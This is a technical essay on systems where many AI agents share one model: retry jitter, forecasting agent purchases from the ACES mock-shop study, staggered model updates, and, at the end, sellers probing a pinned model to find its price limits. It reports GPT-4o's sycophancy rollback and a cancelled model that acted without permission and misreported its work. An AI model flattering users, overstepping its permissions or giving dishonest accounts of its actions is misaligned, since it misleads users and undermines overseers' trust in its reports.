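AWS published tests of these methods in *Jitter* (Brooker, 2015), which concludes that exponential backoff is good but does not by itself prevent wasted time and effort. In the tests, clients competed to change the same data, and the database rejected a change if another client had changed the data first. If 100 such clients stay in step, only one succeeds in each round, so they need 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 attempts. Longer waits only put more time between the rounds. *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that backoff without jitter did so much worse than the other methods that AWS had to drop it from the comparison charts.

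Jitter also needs a wide enough window. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes new retry settings for the software customers use to call its services, which become the default on November 10, 2026. Under these settings, a client waits up to 50 milliseconds before its first retry after a brief fault, and up to 1 second if the service refused the request because of a rate limit.

| Window for the random wait | Average rate from 10,000 clients during the window |
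|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds (first retry after a brief fault) | 200,000 a second |
| 1 second (first retry after a rate-limit refusal) | 10,000 a second |
| 20 seconds (AWS's cap) | 500 a second |
| 60 seconds | 167 a second |

If the booking service can handle 1,000 requests a second and ordinary traffic uses 700, retries can use the other 300. Retries from 10,000 clients then need to be spread over at least 33 seconds, and a full minute would leave room for random variation. AWS's 20-second cap would be too short, and with the default limit of three attempts, no client waits even that long. A builder running many agents therefore has to calculate the window instead of relying on defaults.

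Even a wide window may not help in a long overload. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, points out that in that case delaying requests helps only if it reduces the total work. If a million customers each visit a website about once a day, making them wait after an error doesn't reduce the number of visits. But workers that finish one request before starting the next send fewer requests when they wait. An agent that makes one call at a time behaves like these workers. Agents that a scheduler starts for each incoming email behave more like the customers, because the scheduler keeps starting new ones however long the earlier ones wait.

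### Limiting retries and refusing work

The simplest limit is to let only one layer retry. In a system with three layers that would each make up to four attempts, this reduces the maximum number of calls from 64 to 4. The builder has to find and switch off the automatic retries in the other layers. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends retrying at a single point for operations that use few resources, but notes that retrying at the top layer can waste work that lower layers have already done.

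A retry budget limits how many retries a client can make over time. In AWS's version, each client starts with 500 tokens. A retry uses 14 tokens after a brief fault and 5 after a rate-limit refusal. A successful retry returns the tokens it used, and a request that succeeds the first time adds one token, up to the maximum of 500. When the tokens run out, the client still makes first attempts but no retries. AWS estimates that the token count starts to fall when about 22 percent of requests fail because of faults, or about 32 percent because of rate limits.

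This protects a service from one persistent client, but much less from a large population of agents. A full budget allows 35 retries after faults, so 10,000 agents with separate budgets could send 350,000 retries before they all ran out. Agents that start afresh for each task may get a full budget each time, and so never run out. An operator can avoid both problems by routing all its agents' calls through one gateway with a shared budget.

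A circuit breaker stops all calls to a service when the error rate passes a threshold, and later lets a few through to check whether the service has recovered. The Amazon Builders' Library recommends token budgets instead, because circuit breakers are hard to test and can lengthen recovery. Identical agents with identical breakers may also all resume at the same moment, so each breaker needs a random delay before it lets calls through again.

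The service can protect itself by load shedding, or refusing excess requests quickly, before they take up much capacity. It should also drop queued requests whose clients have stopped waiting. Each refusal can include a time to try again, and the service can vary that time between clients, so that 10,000 refused agents, for example, could be spread over the next minute. This works only if clients wait until the time they are given. AWS's client software extends its own wait by at most 5 seconds, so its first retry after a rate-limit refusal comes within 6 seconds, even if the service specifies a longer wait.

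Before allowing retries, the builder needs to make sure repeating a request doesn't repeat its effect. For example, a booking may have gone through even though the confirmation got lost. If each booking has a unique key, the service can recognize the second request and return the original result instead of booking again.

### Staggering schedules

Scheduled requests can arrive all at once even when nothing has failed. The Amazon Builders' Library describes clients whose requests cluster in the first few seconds of each minute, or just after midnight for daily jobs. Amazon's engineers worked with these clients to spread out their schedules and then needed less server capacity for the same work.

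For scheduled jobs, the Amazon Builders' Library recommends giving each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one every time. Jobs that interfere with each other then do so in a regular pattern, which makes the cause easier to find. Fixed offsets work for jobs that follow the clock, such as one that runs every day at 9:17. Jobs that wait for an interval after the previous run ends need a new random interval each time, because they can synchronize as the routers did.

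### Where jitter in a network library isn't enough

All these methods work for agents, since a server handles a request the same way whether it came from a person, a script or a language model. But a network library typically adds jitter only after a request has failed, and agents make many timing decisions before that. Agents can also keep retrying a website that is down until a limit stops them, while people may give up and come back at different times.

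When a user asks an agent to check flight prices every morning, the model may choose the exact time. If 30 percent of 30,000 agents choose 9:00, the airline's server receives 9,000 requests at once. Such clustering is plausible because copies often agree on other open questions, but its size has to be measured. A builder can ask 200 fresh copies to schedule the task and count how many choose each minute. The user rarely cares about the exact minute, so the model can choose the hour and the program can set the second within it from a hash of the user's ID. Spread over an hour, requests from 30,000 agents arrive at about eight a second.

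News can also make agents act at the same time, and the sender can best prevent this. If it delivers an alert to 30,000 agents over ten minutes, 50 start each second instead of all of them at once. The first agents to receive the alert may gain an advantage, so the sender should change the order each time. When an event has a fixed start, such as a ticket sale at ten o'clock, an agent that waits may miss the chance to buy its user a ticket. The seller can instead let agents register in advance and draw lots for places in the queue.

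When a model rewords a failed request, the software that limits retries may not recognize it as a retry. Suppose a hotel search fails and the model changes "hotels in Lisbon" to "Lisbon accommodation". The network library treats this as a new request, so it applies no backoff and doesn't count it against the retry budget. If the model tries four wordings and the library attempts each three times, the search service receives 12 requests. Rewording a booking request is riskier, because the new version could get a new idempotency key and the booking could be made twice.

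The program around the model should therefore count attempts per task and derive the booking key from the task instead of the wording. It should also distinguish "no results", where rephrasing makes sense, from "service overloaded", where rephrasing only adds load. When the service is overloaded, the program can block the tool until the wait is over, which is more reliable than telling the model to wait.

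Agents may also all switch to the same fallback. Suppose two search services can each handle 1,000 requests a second and each receives 700. If the first fails and all its agents move to the second, the second receives 1,400 requests a second and fails too. The operator can let about a third of the agents switch, which brings the second service to 933, and make the rest wait. The operator can choose which ones switch by hashing each agent's ID, the same method that can spread agents over delivery slots. When the first service recovers, the agents should return gradually.

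An operator can test these measures together by running simulated agents at peak load against a test copy of the service. The operator switches the service off for five minutes, turns it back on and counts the calls per second until the load returns to normal. If the load returns to normal only after someone restarts the service or blocks traffic, the retry limits are too loose. The test should include slow answers and rate-limit refusals as well as complete outages, because the model and the network library may respond differently to each.

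## Forecasting what a population of shopping agents buys

Random delays can keep a shop's website running when thousands of agents arrive, but the shop still has to decide how much of each product to stock. Last year's sales are a reasonable guide when the customers are human, but when they are agents, a product's sales also depend on which models the agents run on. Sales can therefore change overnight when a provider releases a new version.

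### From a request to a purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent for a fitness watch under $150 for her father. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes a process in which the user enters a budget and the recipient's age and tastes. The agent then builds a shortlist, compares prices and reviews, checks availability, and can pay for the chosen item.

The forecast depends on whether the user or the agent makes the final choice. If the agent only offers a shortlist of five, the model determines which products the user chooses from, but if the agent also makes the purchase, it buys the product the model ranks highest. Some users delegate only small purchases. According to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, which is too little for a large purchase such as a washing machine.

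### How much buying people delegate

Published figures for AI's share of online orders range from under 1 percent to almost a quarter, mainly because they count different things. The high figures come from Salesforce, whose software many online shops use, and cover all sales that AI "influenced". For the 2025 holidays, Salesforce credited AI with about 20 percent of online sales, or $262 billion. RetailWire's *Did Holiday 2025 Mark a Shift Into the 'Agentic Shopping' Retail Era?* (2026) explains that this includes sales that shops attribute to personalized recommendations and better customer service. For the 2026 season, Sostav's *Шопинг-агенты тратят на покупки больше людей* gives Salesforce's figure as 23 percent of orders.

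TechTarget's *At this juncture, AI's influence on e-commerce is still muddy* (2025) found little outside data to support such a large effect. AI assistants sent less than 1 percent of the traffic to major US retail sites in December 2025, according to Sensor Tower data in Asianet Newsable's *AI-Driven Shopping Traffic Surges Sevenfold, Led By Walmart, Target* (2026). Both figures could be right, since a recommendation on the shop's own site counts as influence but brings in no traffic from outside.

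Purchases that agents complete are much rarer. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that around Black Friday 2026, agents placed orders at 55 percent of the retailers studied by Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, but made well under 1 percent of all purchases. The research firm eMarketer forecasts $1.44 billion of such sales in the United States for all of 2026, less than half a percent of what Americans spent online in November and December 2025 alone.

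The number is growing fast from this low base. Forter, another fraud-prevention company, counted 115 times as many agent orders between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as a year earlier. The payments company Stripe reported that agents' spending through its Link wallet rose 95 percent from the previous Friday to Black Friday, but total US online spending more than tripled between the same two days, so spending by Link's agents grew more slowly than online spending overall.

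Many people are reluctant to let an agent pay. PYMNTS's *Holiday Retail’s AI Test Starts With Who Gets to Hit Buy* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey in which 24 percent of consumers said they would let an agent shop and buy for them, and 14 percent said they would let the AI app store their card. In Accertify's research, only 8 percent of consumers had let an agent buy something.

If agents make 1 percent of purchases, a 20-point change in their choices moves a product's total share by 0.2 points. Delegated buying is therefore still too small to disrupt most sellers' stock plans, though it could matter sooner for products that appeal to early adopters.

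### A mock shop with eight products

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on what agents choose. They built ACES, a simulated shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including fitness watches, staplers and washing machines. Each agent received a screenshot and an instruction to buy a good product for someone who had given no particular requirements. It could not scroll, read full reviews or look up the user's earlier purchases.

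The main experiments, in August and September 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning. Each model shopped 1,000 times in each category, with the products in a new random order every time. A product's market share is the fraction of runs in which the agent chose it. A few products often got most of the sales, and the favorites differed between models. Agents never chose some products. If a product gets no sales in 1,000 independent runs, its true share is very likely below 0.3 percent, or 300 sales in 100,000.

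Agents also sometimes missed a clearly better offer. When all eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one in 28.7 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 15.1 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. In some written explanations, agents dismissed a lower price as a display error or favored the "standard" price of the other products.

### Estimating what drives the choice

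To find out what moved the agents, Besbes and colleagues randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags. They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose from a list. It gives each product j a score:

U_j = position effect + tag effects + a ln(price) + b ln(number of reviews) + c × rating + θ_j

The last term, θ_j, covers everything else about the product, such as its brand and picture. The probability that the agent chooses product j is:

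P_j = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k)

The sum runs over all eight products. If nothing else changes, raising a product's score by x multiplies its odds of selection by exp(x). For GPT-4.1, an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop adds 0.802 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. The tag would raise a product's selection rate from 10 percent to 19.9 percent.

| Change to a product with a 10% share | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
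|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

*New share after each change, from the estimates by Besbes and colleagues.*

Each effect has the same direction in every model, but its size varies. A shop's own endorsement tag raises a product's share of purchases far more than a modest discount does, especially with Gemini. The tag had an even larger effect when the agents received the products as a text list instead of a screenshot, raising a 10 percent share to between 56 and 73 percent.

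### Position effects

The position estimates also show how eight identical products would divide the sales.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, from left | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% |
| Bottom row, from left | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

*Predicted shares for identical products, calculated from the estimates by Besbes and colleagues. Without position effects, every share would be 12.5 percent.*

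No single position is best for all three models. The top left corner attracts three times its even share with GPT-4.1, but slightly less than that share with Claude. A seller that moves from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales with Claude, but could raise it by only 17 percent with Gemini.

Telling the agents to ignore position reduced its effect but did not remove it. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 3.5 with Claude, 2.9 with GPT-4.1 and 1.9 with Gemini before the instruction, and by 2.8, 2.7 and 1.5 after it. Position still mattered when a text list replaced the screenshot. Claude's odds of choosing the first product in the list were 7.5 times its odds of choosing an identical one in last place.

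For this reason, shares from a shuffled test can't be used directly as a sales forecast. A forecaster needs to either test the shop's actual pages or add the position effects back in.

### How a new title or a new model moves sales

Sellers can influence what agents buy by rewriting a product's title. Besbes and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the sales shares for one category and asked it to improve the title of one randomly chosen product without inventing features. They ran 200 purchases before the change and 200 after, showing the products in the same shuffled orders both times. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini.

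Most of the gain came from a few cases. Only 6 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer model showed a statistically significant change, with gains of 9 to 24 points. For one desk pad, the new title put words such as "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front. This raised the pad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 and 5.3 with Claude, while the 2-point change with Gemini could have been chance. Only one seller in the experiment could rewrite its title. If its rivals did the same, some of the gain would probably disappear.

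A new model version can have a similar effect without any change to the shop. During the experiments, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the same products on sale, the Fitbit Versa watch lost 25 points of market share and a Kenmore washing machine lost 26. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed. The new version also favored products in the top row, which the preview version had slightly disfavored.

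A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row increased significantly between early August and late September. Being in that row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.4 in the earlier test and 1.9 in the later one. Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed over the same period.

Newer versions of the study add Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Agents have become better at finding a product that is clearly best, but position effects remain and still differ between models. Providers have since replaced these models too, and there appears to be no comparable randomized test of the leading models of mid-2026. The test in which Claude models bought coffee used newer models, but it used the same list throughout and did not vary prices. The percentages in the tables therefore shouldn't be used in a current forecast,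 but the method still works.

### From market shares to stock

Suppose a retailer expects AI agents to buy 100,000 fitness watches and has 30,000 units of one particular watch. Agents built on model A choose that watch 45 percent of the time, and agents built on model B choose it 25 percent of the time. If all the agents run on A, they try to buy 45,000 and the watch sells out. If they all run on B, they buy 25,000 and 5,000 are left over. In a mixed population, the stock is enough only if agents running on A make no more than a quarter of the purchases.

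Chance has little effect on total sales at this scale. If purchases are independent, the standard deviation is about 157 units under model A and 137 under model B, while expected sales differ by 20,000 units between the two models. That difference is 20 percentage points, and the Fitbit's share changed by more than that when Google updated Gemini.

How many watches to order depends on how much the retailer loses by ordering too many or too few. Suppose it earns $30 on each watch it sells and loses $10 on each one left over. Every watch between the 25,000th and the 45,000th sells only if the agents run on A. If the probability of that is q, ordering the extra watches raises expected profit when 30q is greater than 10(1 − q), or when q is above 25 percent.

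When one product sells out, the demand shifted to other products can also make one of them sell out. Under A, the 30,000 watches run out after about 66,700 purchases. In the logit model, the other products then divide that watch's 45 percent share in proportion to their own shares, so a second watch with 30 percent rises to about 55 percent. Its total sales reach about 38,200 instead of 30,000, and a retailer with 32,000 in stock runs out of that one too. The proportional split is an assumption. If the second watch is the same model in another color, it may take nearly all the extra demand.

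Agents can make a shortage worse if they don't know about it. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* notes that Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying inside ChatGPT, did not include stock availability. An agent that can't see stock levels can keep trying to order a sold-out watch. But telling agents that stock is low may reduce demand. In the mock shop, a tag such as "Only 3 remaining" made Gemini less likely to choose the product and had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1.

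### What restores variety

The ACES agents bought for a typical person with no special wishes. Real users often say what they want, and agents usually comply. When a user named a brand or set a budget that only one product met, all three main models chose that product every time. If 60 percent of requests determine the product, the choice of model affects only the other 40 percent, and a 20-point difference between models on those requests becomes 8 points overall.

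Telling agents what their users prefer spreads purchases only if those preferences differ. Besbes and colleagues also told the agents to ignore position and told them that the user was price sensitive. If one of eight otherwise identical products costs 20 percent less, the estimates, with position effects set aside, give it a share of 17 to 18 percent under the ordinary instructions, but 33 to 53 percent, depending on the model, when the user is price sensitive. If a million users all ask for a bargain, their agents will concentrate their purchases on the cheapest product. Different budgets spread purchases better, because they rule out different products for different users.

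Different models can produce very different total demand even when they simulate the same varied group of users. *MatrAIx* (2026) had three models simulate the same groups of customers choosing a plan for Notion, a note-taking service. About 76 percent of the customers simulated by GPT 5.5 chose a paid plan, compared with 23 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 94 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from more than 1,000 answers, and the gaps are too large to be sampling error. The percentages aren't sales forecasts, because the models were simulating customers instead of shopping for them.

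Purchase history may add more variety, because an agent that knows which toothpaste a household buys can reorder it. Reordering would also preserve old habits, including any that began with an earlier model's recommendation. ACES did not test the effect of purchase history. Retailers also add variety because their products, prices and page layouts differ, but they add less if some block agents and the rest receive all the agents' orders.

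### A procedure for forecasting sales

The forecaster should start with a sample of real requests, in the customers' own words and with their budgets. Shops can use their search logs and chat transcripts, with personal details removed. An invented request such as "buy a good watch" would exaggerate the model's influence if most customers give more detail.

The forecaster then runs every request on each major model, using the shop's current pages and the instructions that real shopping apps use. If there are 400 independent requests and a model picks a watch for 45 percent of them, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, or 2,500 units in 100,000 purchases. This figure assumes 400 different requests, not one request repeated 400 times.

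The forecaster then weights each model's result by its share of delegated purchases. If 60 percent come from agents on A and 40 percent from agents on B, the watch's expected share is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25 = 37 percent. A model's share of chatbot users is a poor substitute for these weights, because users of one app may delegate more purchases than users of another. Where agents don't identify their model, the forecaster should try a range of weights. The full forecast adds human customers:

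Total share = d × (agents' share) + (1 − d) × (people's share)

Here d is the fraction of purchases that agents make. People who ask an assistant for advice and then buy for themselves belong in the second group, but their choices may also change when the model changes. On Black Friday 2026, US retailers earned 126 percent more revenue per visit from shoppers sent by AI tools than from other shoppers, according to Adobe data in PYMNTS's *Black Friday’s Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026).

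Before ordering stock, the forecaster should rerun the test with one thing changed at a time. The most useful changes are a newer model version, a different page order, a rewritten title on a rival product, an endorsement tag on another product, and the favorite selling out. The range of results is more useful for stock planning than the average, because an average of 37,000 watches may never occur if nearly all the agents switch between A and B together. In that case, a small first order with a fast resupply is safer than one order for the average. Once sales begin, the retailer can compare the first few thousand agent purchases with the predicted shares and adjust the second order.

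## Updating a model that many agents use at once

A sales forecast is valid only while the agents behave as they did in the test, and a provider can change the behavior of all of them on the same day. It can do this most obviously by releasing new weights, as Google did with Gemini during the mock-shop experiments. But the agents' behavior can also change when the weights stay the same.

| What changes | How it reaches every agent | Does calling a fixed model version prevent it? |
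|---|---|---|
| New weights behind an unchanged name | The next request goes to the new model | Yes |
| Forced retirement | Requests to the old model fail | Only until the shutdown date |
| System prompt | The app's owner edits the prompt that all its agents receive | No |
| Default settings | The app starts to use, for example, less reasoning | No, but setting the value explicitly does |
| Router, which picks a model for each request | A new rule sends some requests to a smaller model | Only if the agent bypasses the router |
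| Safety filter | A separate program starts to block some requests or answers | No |

### Pinning a version until it retires

Providers often offer a model under two names. An alias such as "gpt-5" can point to different weights over time, while a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" always refers to the same ones. Pinning means calling the snapshot. It lets the builder choose when to switch, but only until the provider shuts the snapshot down. On November 18, 2026, the retirement schedule published by OpenAI included these models:

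| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5, alias and snapshot | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | gpt-6.1-sol |
| o3, alias and snapshot | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | gpt-6.1-sol |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | gpt-6-luna |
| gpt-5.1, alias and snapshot | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | gpt-6-sol |

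OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster change. The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in the table got only three months, and preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on their clouds, so agents on the same model may have to switch at different times.

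Retiring models can make agents more alike. Agents on the four models that shut down in January may choose differently from one another today, but if their builders all follow the recommendation, they will all run on GPT-6 Luna. At its default setting, that model did badly in the two-road experiment.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. An earlier copy of the schedule, quoted on OpenAI's developer forum in *Clarification needed*, listed GPT-5.5 as the replacement for gpt-5. A builder who tested GPT-5.5 then would have to test again to follow the current recommendation. Some settings may also stop working. Claude models from version 4.7 on return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default, so a builder who used temperature to vary its agents would see every request fail.

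### Scores that hide changed behavior

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models ChatGPT then used. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. As many as 8.2 percent of the answers may have gone from right to wrong and 4 percent from wrong to right, since the accuracy score shows only the difference between the two.

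Some of these changes could be chance, so the researchers also ran each version twice on an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both months, and 27 percent of its opinions changed between the March and June versions. Between two runs of the same version, only 2.8 percent changed for March and 7.0 percent for June.

An update can also break or restore a model's compatibility with the program around it. In an agent that searched Wikipedia, GPT-4 gave the exact correct answer to 1.2 percent of questions in March and 37.8 percent in June. In one March example, the model found the right answer but wrote it in a format the program couldn't read.

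Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that all 500 numbers in the paper's math test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. The critics tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that it almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They also objected that the paper counted code as a failure if the model put any extra text around it.

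Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers and a test that removed the extra text from GPT-4's code. With that text removed, the share of correct code rose from 52 to 70 percent. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set of numbers still fell from 84 to 51 percent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the critics, because they left out composites with a factor below 30, while the revised paper included even numbers, which GPT-4 could easily recognize in March.

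The critics argue that the paper shows a change in the model's behavior (what it does in response to a particular prompt) but not in its capability (what it can do). This distinction matters for judging the model, but much less for predicting how a population of agents will behave. If all the agents switch from "prime" to "composite" on one day, they cause the same disruption whether or not the model's capability changed. The large changes may not be typical, however. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over time on common benchmarks and, according to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, found that most shifts were below 5 percent.

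Newer evidence shows that agents' choices can also change from one model to the next. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same requests on five Claude models. When asked to add a cache, agents on Sonnet 4.5 never wrote their own, but agents on Fable 5 did so in 57 percent of their choices, often passing over Redis, the previous top choice. Amplifying has a commercial interest in such tests because it sells private benchmarks to software vendors. The 57 percent comes from only 28 choices, but the rise from zero is too large to be sampling error.

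Most categories changed less, and the most common choice stayed the same in 13 of the 19 categories that Amplifying compared with its earlier study. That study, *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), found that three older Claude models agreed on the top tool in 18 of 20 categories when projects in different programming languages were counted separately. A vendor therefore has to test its own category, because the average across categories is a poor guide to any single one.

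### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), before the launch the company ran automated tests of ability and behavior, checked safety, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version, but some experts said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discourage it.

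A larger user trial would probably not have caught the sycophancy. OpenAI measured reactions such as thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them. Adding users would have made the measurements more precise without removing this bias. The update also added these ratings as a training signal. OpenAI thinks the sycophancy may have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, which is a reason to test the complete release as well as its parts.

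By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that behavior problems can block a launch even when user trials look good, and that it will announce even subtle updates.

### Changed actions with unchanged weights

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that the agent had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Without a record of why they had chosen their last steps, agents repeated themselves and made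 odd tool choices. On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words.

The new line had passed several weeks of internal testing. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. The deletion bug was harder to find because it affected only sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change hid it in most sessions Anthropic's staff ran.

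These changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. This is a drawback of releasing changes gradually. Unless every log entry records which model, prompt and settings an agent was using, investigators can't tell the effects of one change from those of another.

OpenAI caught a change in agents' behavior before release in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the new model was less lazy than earlier ones, but that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. An average score could have hidden the decline, because the improvement would have offset some of it.

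### Why small trials mislead

Suppose a provider's agents place 40 percent of all orders in a category, and an update cuts one product's share of those orders from 45 to 25 percent. The product immediately loses 0.4 × 20 = 8 percentage points of market share. In a market of a million orders a month, that is 80,000 orders a month. If the provider had first tried the update on 5 percent of its agents, the product would have lost only 0.4 points, which its seller could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

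The provider can see the change much more clearly, because it knows which agents have the update. With 1,000 purchases on each version, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a 20-point drop is unmistakable. But the provider has to compare which products the agents buy, because satisfaction scores may not change if both products suit the users.

Even a provider that measures the right thing can be misled when each agent's result depends on how many others have been updated. In the two-road game, a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road. Suppose agents on the old version take the first road with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Updated agents always take the second road, which has had less traffic.

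| Agents updated | Trip, updated agents | Average trip, other agents | Average trip, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 61.6 min | 61.6 min |
| 5% | 54.4 min | 61.1 min | 60.8 min |
| 10% | 56.8 min | 60.6 min | 60.3 min |
| 33% | 68.0 min | 58.4 min | 61.6 min |
| 50% | 76.0 min | 56.8 min | 66.4 min |
| 100% | 100.0 min | – | 100.0 min |

In a trial on 5 percent of agents, the update saves 6.7 minutes, but releasing it to all of them adds 38 minutes. The updated agents in the trial benefit from most others staying the same, and they lose that advantage in a full release. In the earlier road experiment, a warning similarly worked far better when only about a quarter of the agents received it.

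A second trial of a different size can reveal the problem. At 10 percent, the advantage has fallen to 3.8 minutes, and a straight line through the two results reaches zero at about 17 percent. The provider can also update all its agents in one city and none in another, which shows the effect of full adoption as long as the cities don't share roads or stock.

### A release procedure

The provider should start by replaying recorded tasks on the old and new versions, using the same tools and saved search results, with payments switched off. The sample should include long and interrupted sessions, since short tasks would not have revealed the Claude Code bug. Builders moving to a replacement model can run the same test.

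The next step is to compare what the agents did. If p_k is the share of runs that chose action k on the old version and q_k is the share on the new one, the distance between them is:

D = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

D is the smallest share of choices that must have changed. If one watch's share of choices falls from 45 to 25 percent, a rival's rises from 20 to 40 percent and the rest stay the same, D is 20 percent, even if both watches meet every request. Random variation makes D greater than zero even when nothing has changed, so the tester should also compute it between two sets of runs on the old version. The tester should calculate D separately for each type of task, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total.

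The provider should then simulate full adoption and several mixtures of old and new agents. These simulations matter most when agents compete for roads, stock or appointments.

The provider can release the update in steps, using a hash of each user's ID to choose who moves at each step so that nobody switches back and forth between versions. If it moves a tenth of its agents each week, the product in the example loses 0.8 points of market share a week for ten weeks instead of 8 points in a day. Its final share is the same, but the seller has time to cut its orders and the rival has time to restock. The provider should announce the schedule to everyone at once, so that no seller can profit from early knowledge, and should decide beforehand which results would stop the release.

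To be able to return agents to the old version, the provider has to keep its weights, the matching prompt, settings and filters, and enough computing capacity to run them. Returning every agent at once would cause a second jump of 8 points in the other direction, so the provider should move them back in gradual steps unless the new version is doing harm. Builders can't return to the old model after the provider retires it, so they should finish moving to the new one well before the shutdown date.

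### Staggering and urgent safety fixes

Releasing a fix gradually leaves some agents with a known fault for longer. Suppose 30,000 agents share a fault that makes 1 in 1,000 of them reveal a user's card details each day, which is 30 agents a day. If the provider fixes a tenth of the agents each morning for ten days, 135 more users have their details revealed than if it had fixed them all on the first morning. The number could be much higher if attackers learn of the fault and look for agents that still have it.

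An urgent fix should therefore reach everyone at once, but it can be much narrower than a new model. The provider can block the tool that leaks card details, or require the user's approval before each payment, and then release retrained weights in steps. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, changing the system prompt first and restoring the old weights afterward. A prompt change is quick but can affect unrelated behavior, as the 25-word limit did, so a block in the program around the model is safer when one is available. The provider should test even an urgent fix with a short replay of common tasks, which may take only minutes.

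Builders also need to prepare for an urgent withdrawal, because the promised notice periods don't apply when safety requires a faster change. A builder who has already tested a second model can move its agents to that model the same day, if the service running it has enough capacity.

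## Testing whether an opponent can learn the model and exploit every agent built on it

A builder who pins a model version keeps its agents' behavior steady for months, but this also gives outsiders time to study that behavior. A seller can open an account with the provider, call the same model that a million shopping agents use, and find out which offers work best. It can then make those offers to every agent built on the model. Only the provider could notice this testing, which would appear as a long series of nearly identical requests.

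Suppose the agents will pay up to some fixed price for a suitcase, and the seller knows only that this limit is between $100 and $120. The seller gives a fresh copy of the model a typical user's request, then offers it the suitcase for $110. If the copy accepts, the limit is at least $110, so the seller tries $115 with the next copy. Each answer halves the range, so after eight queries it is about 8 cents wide.

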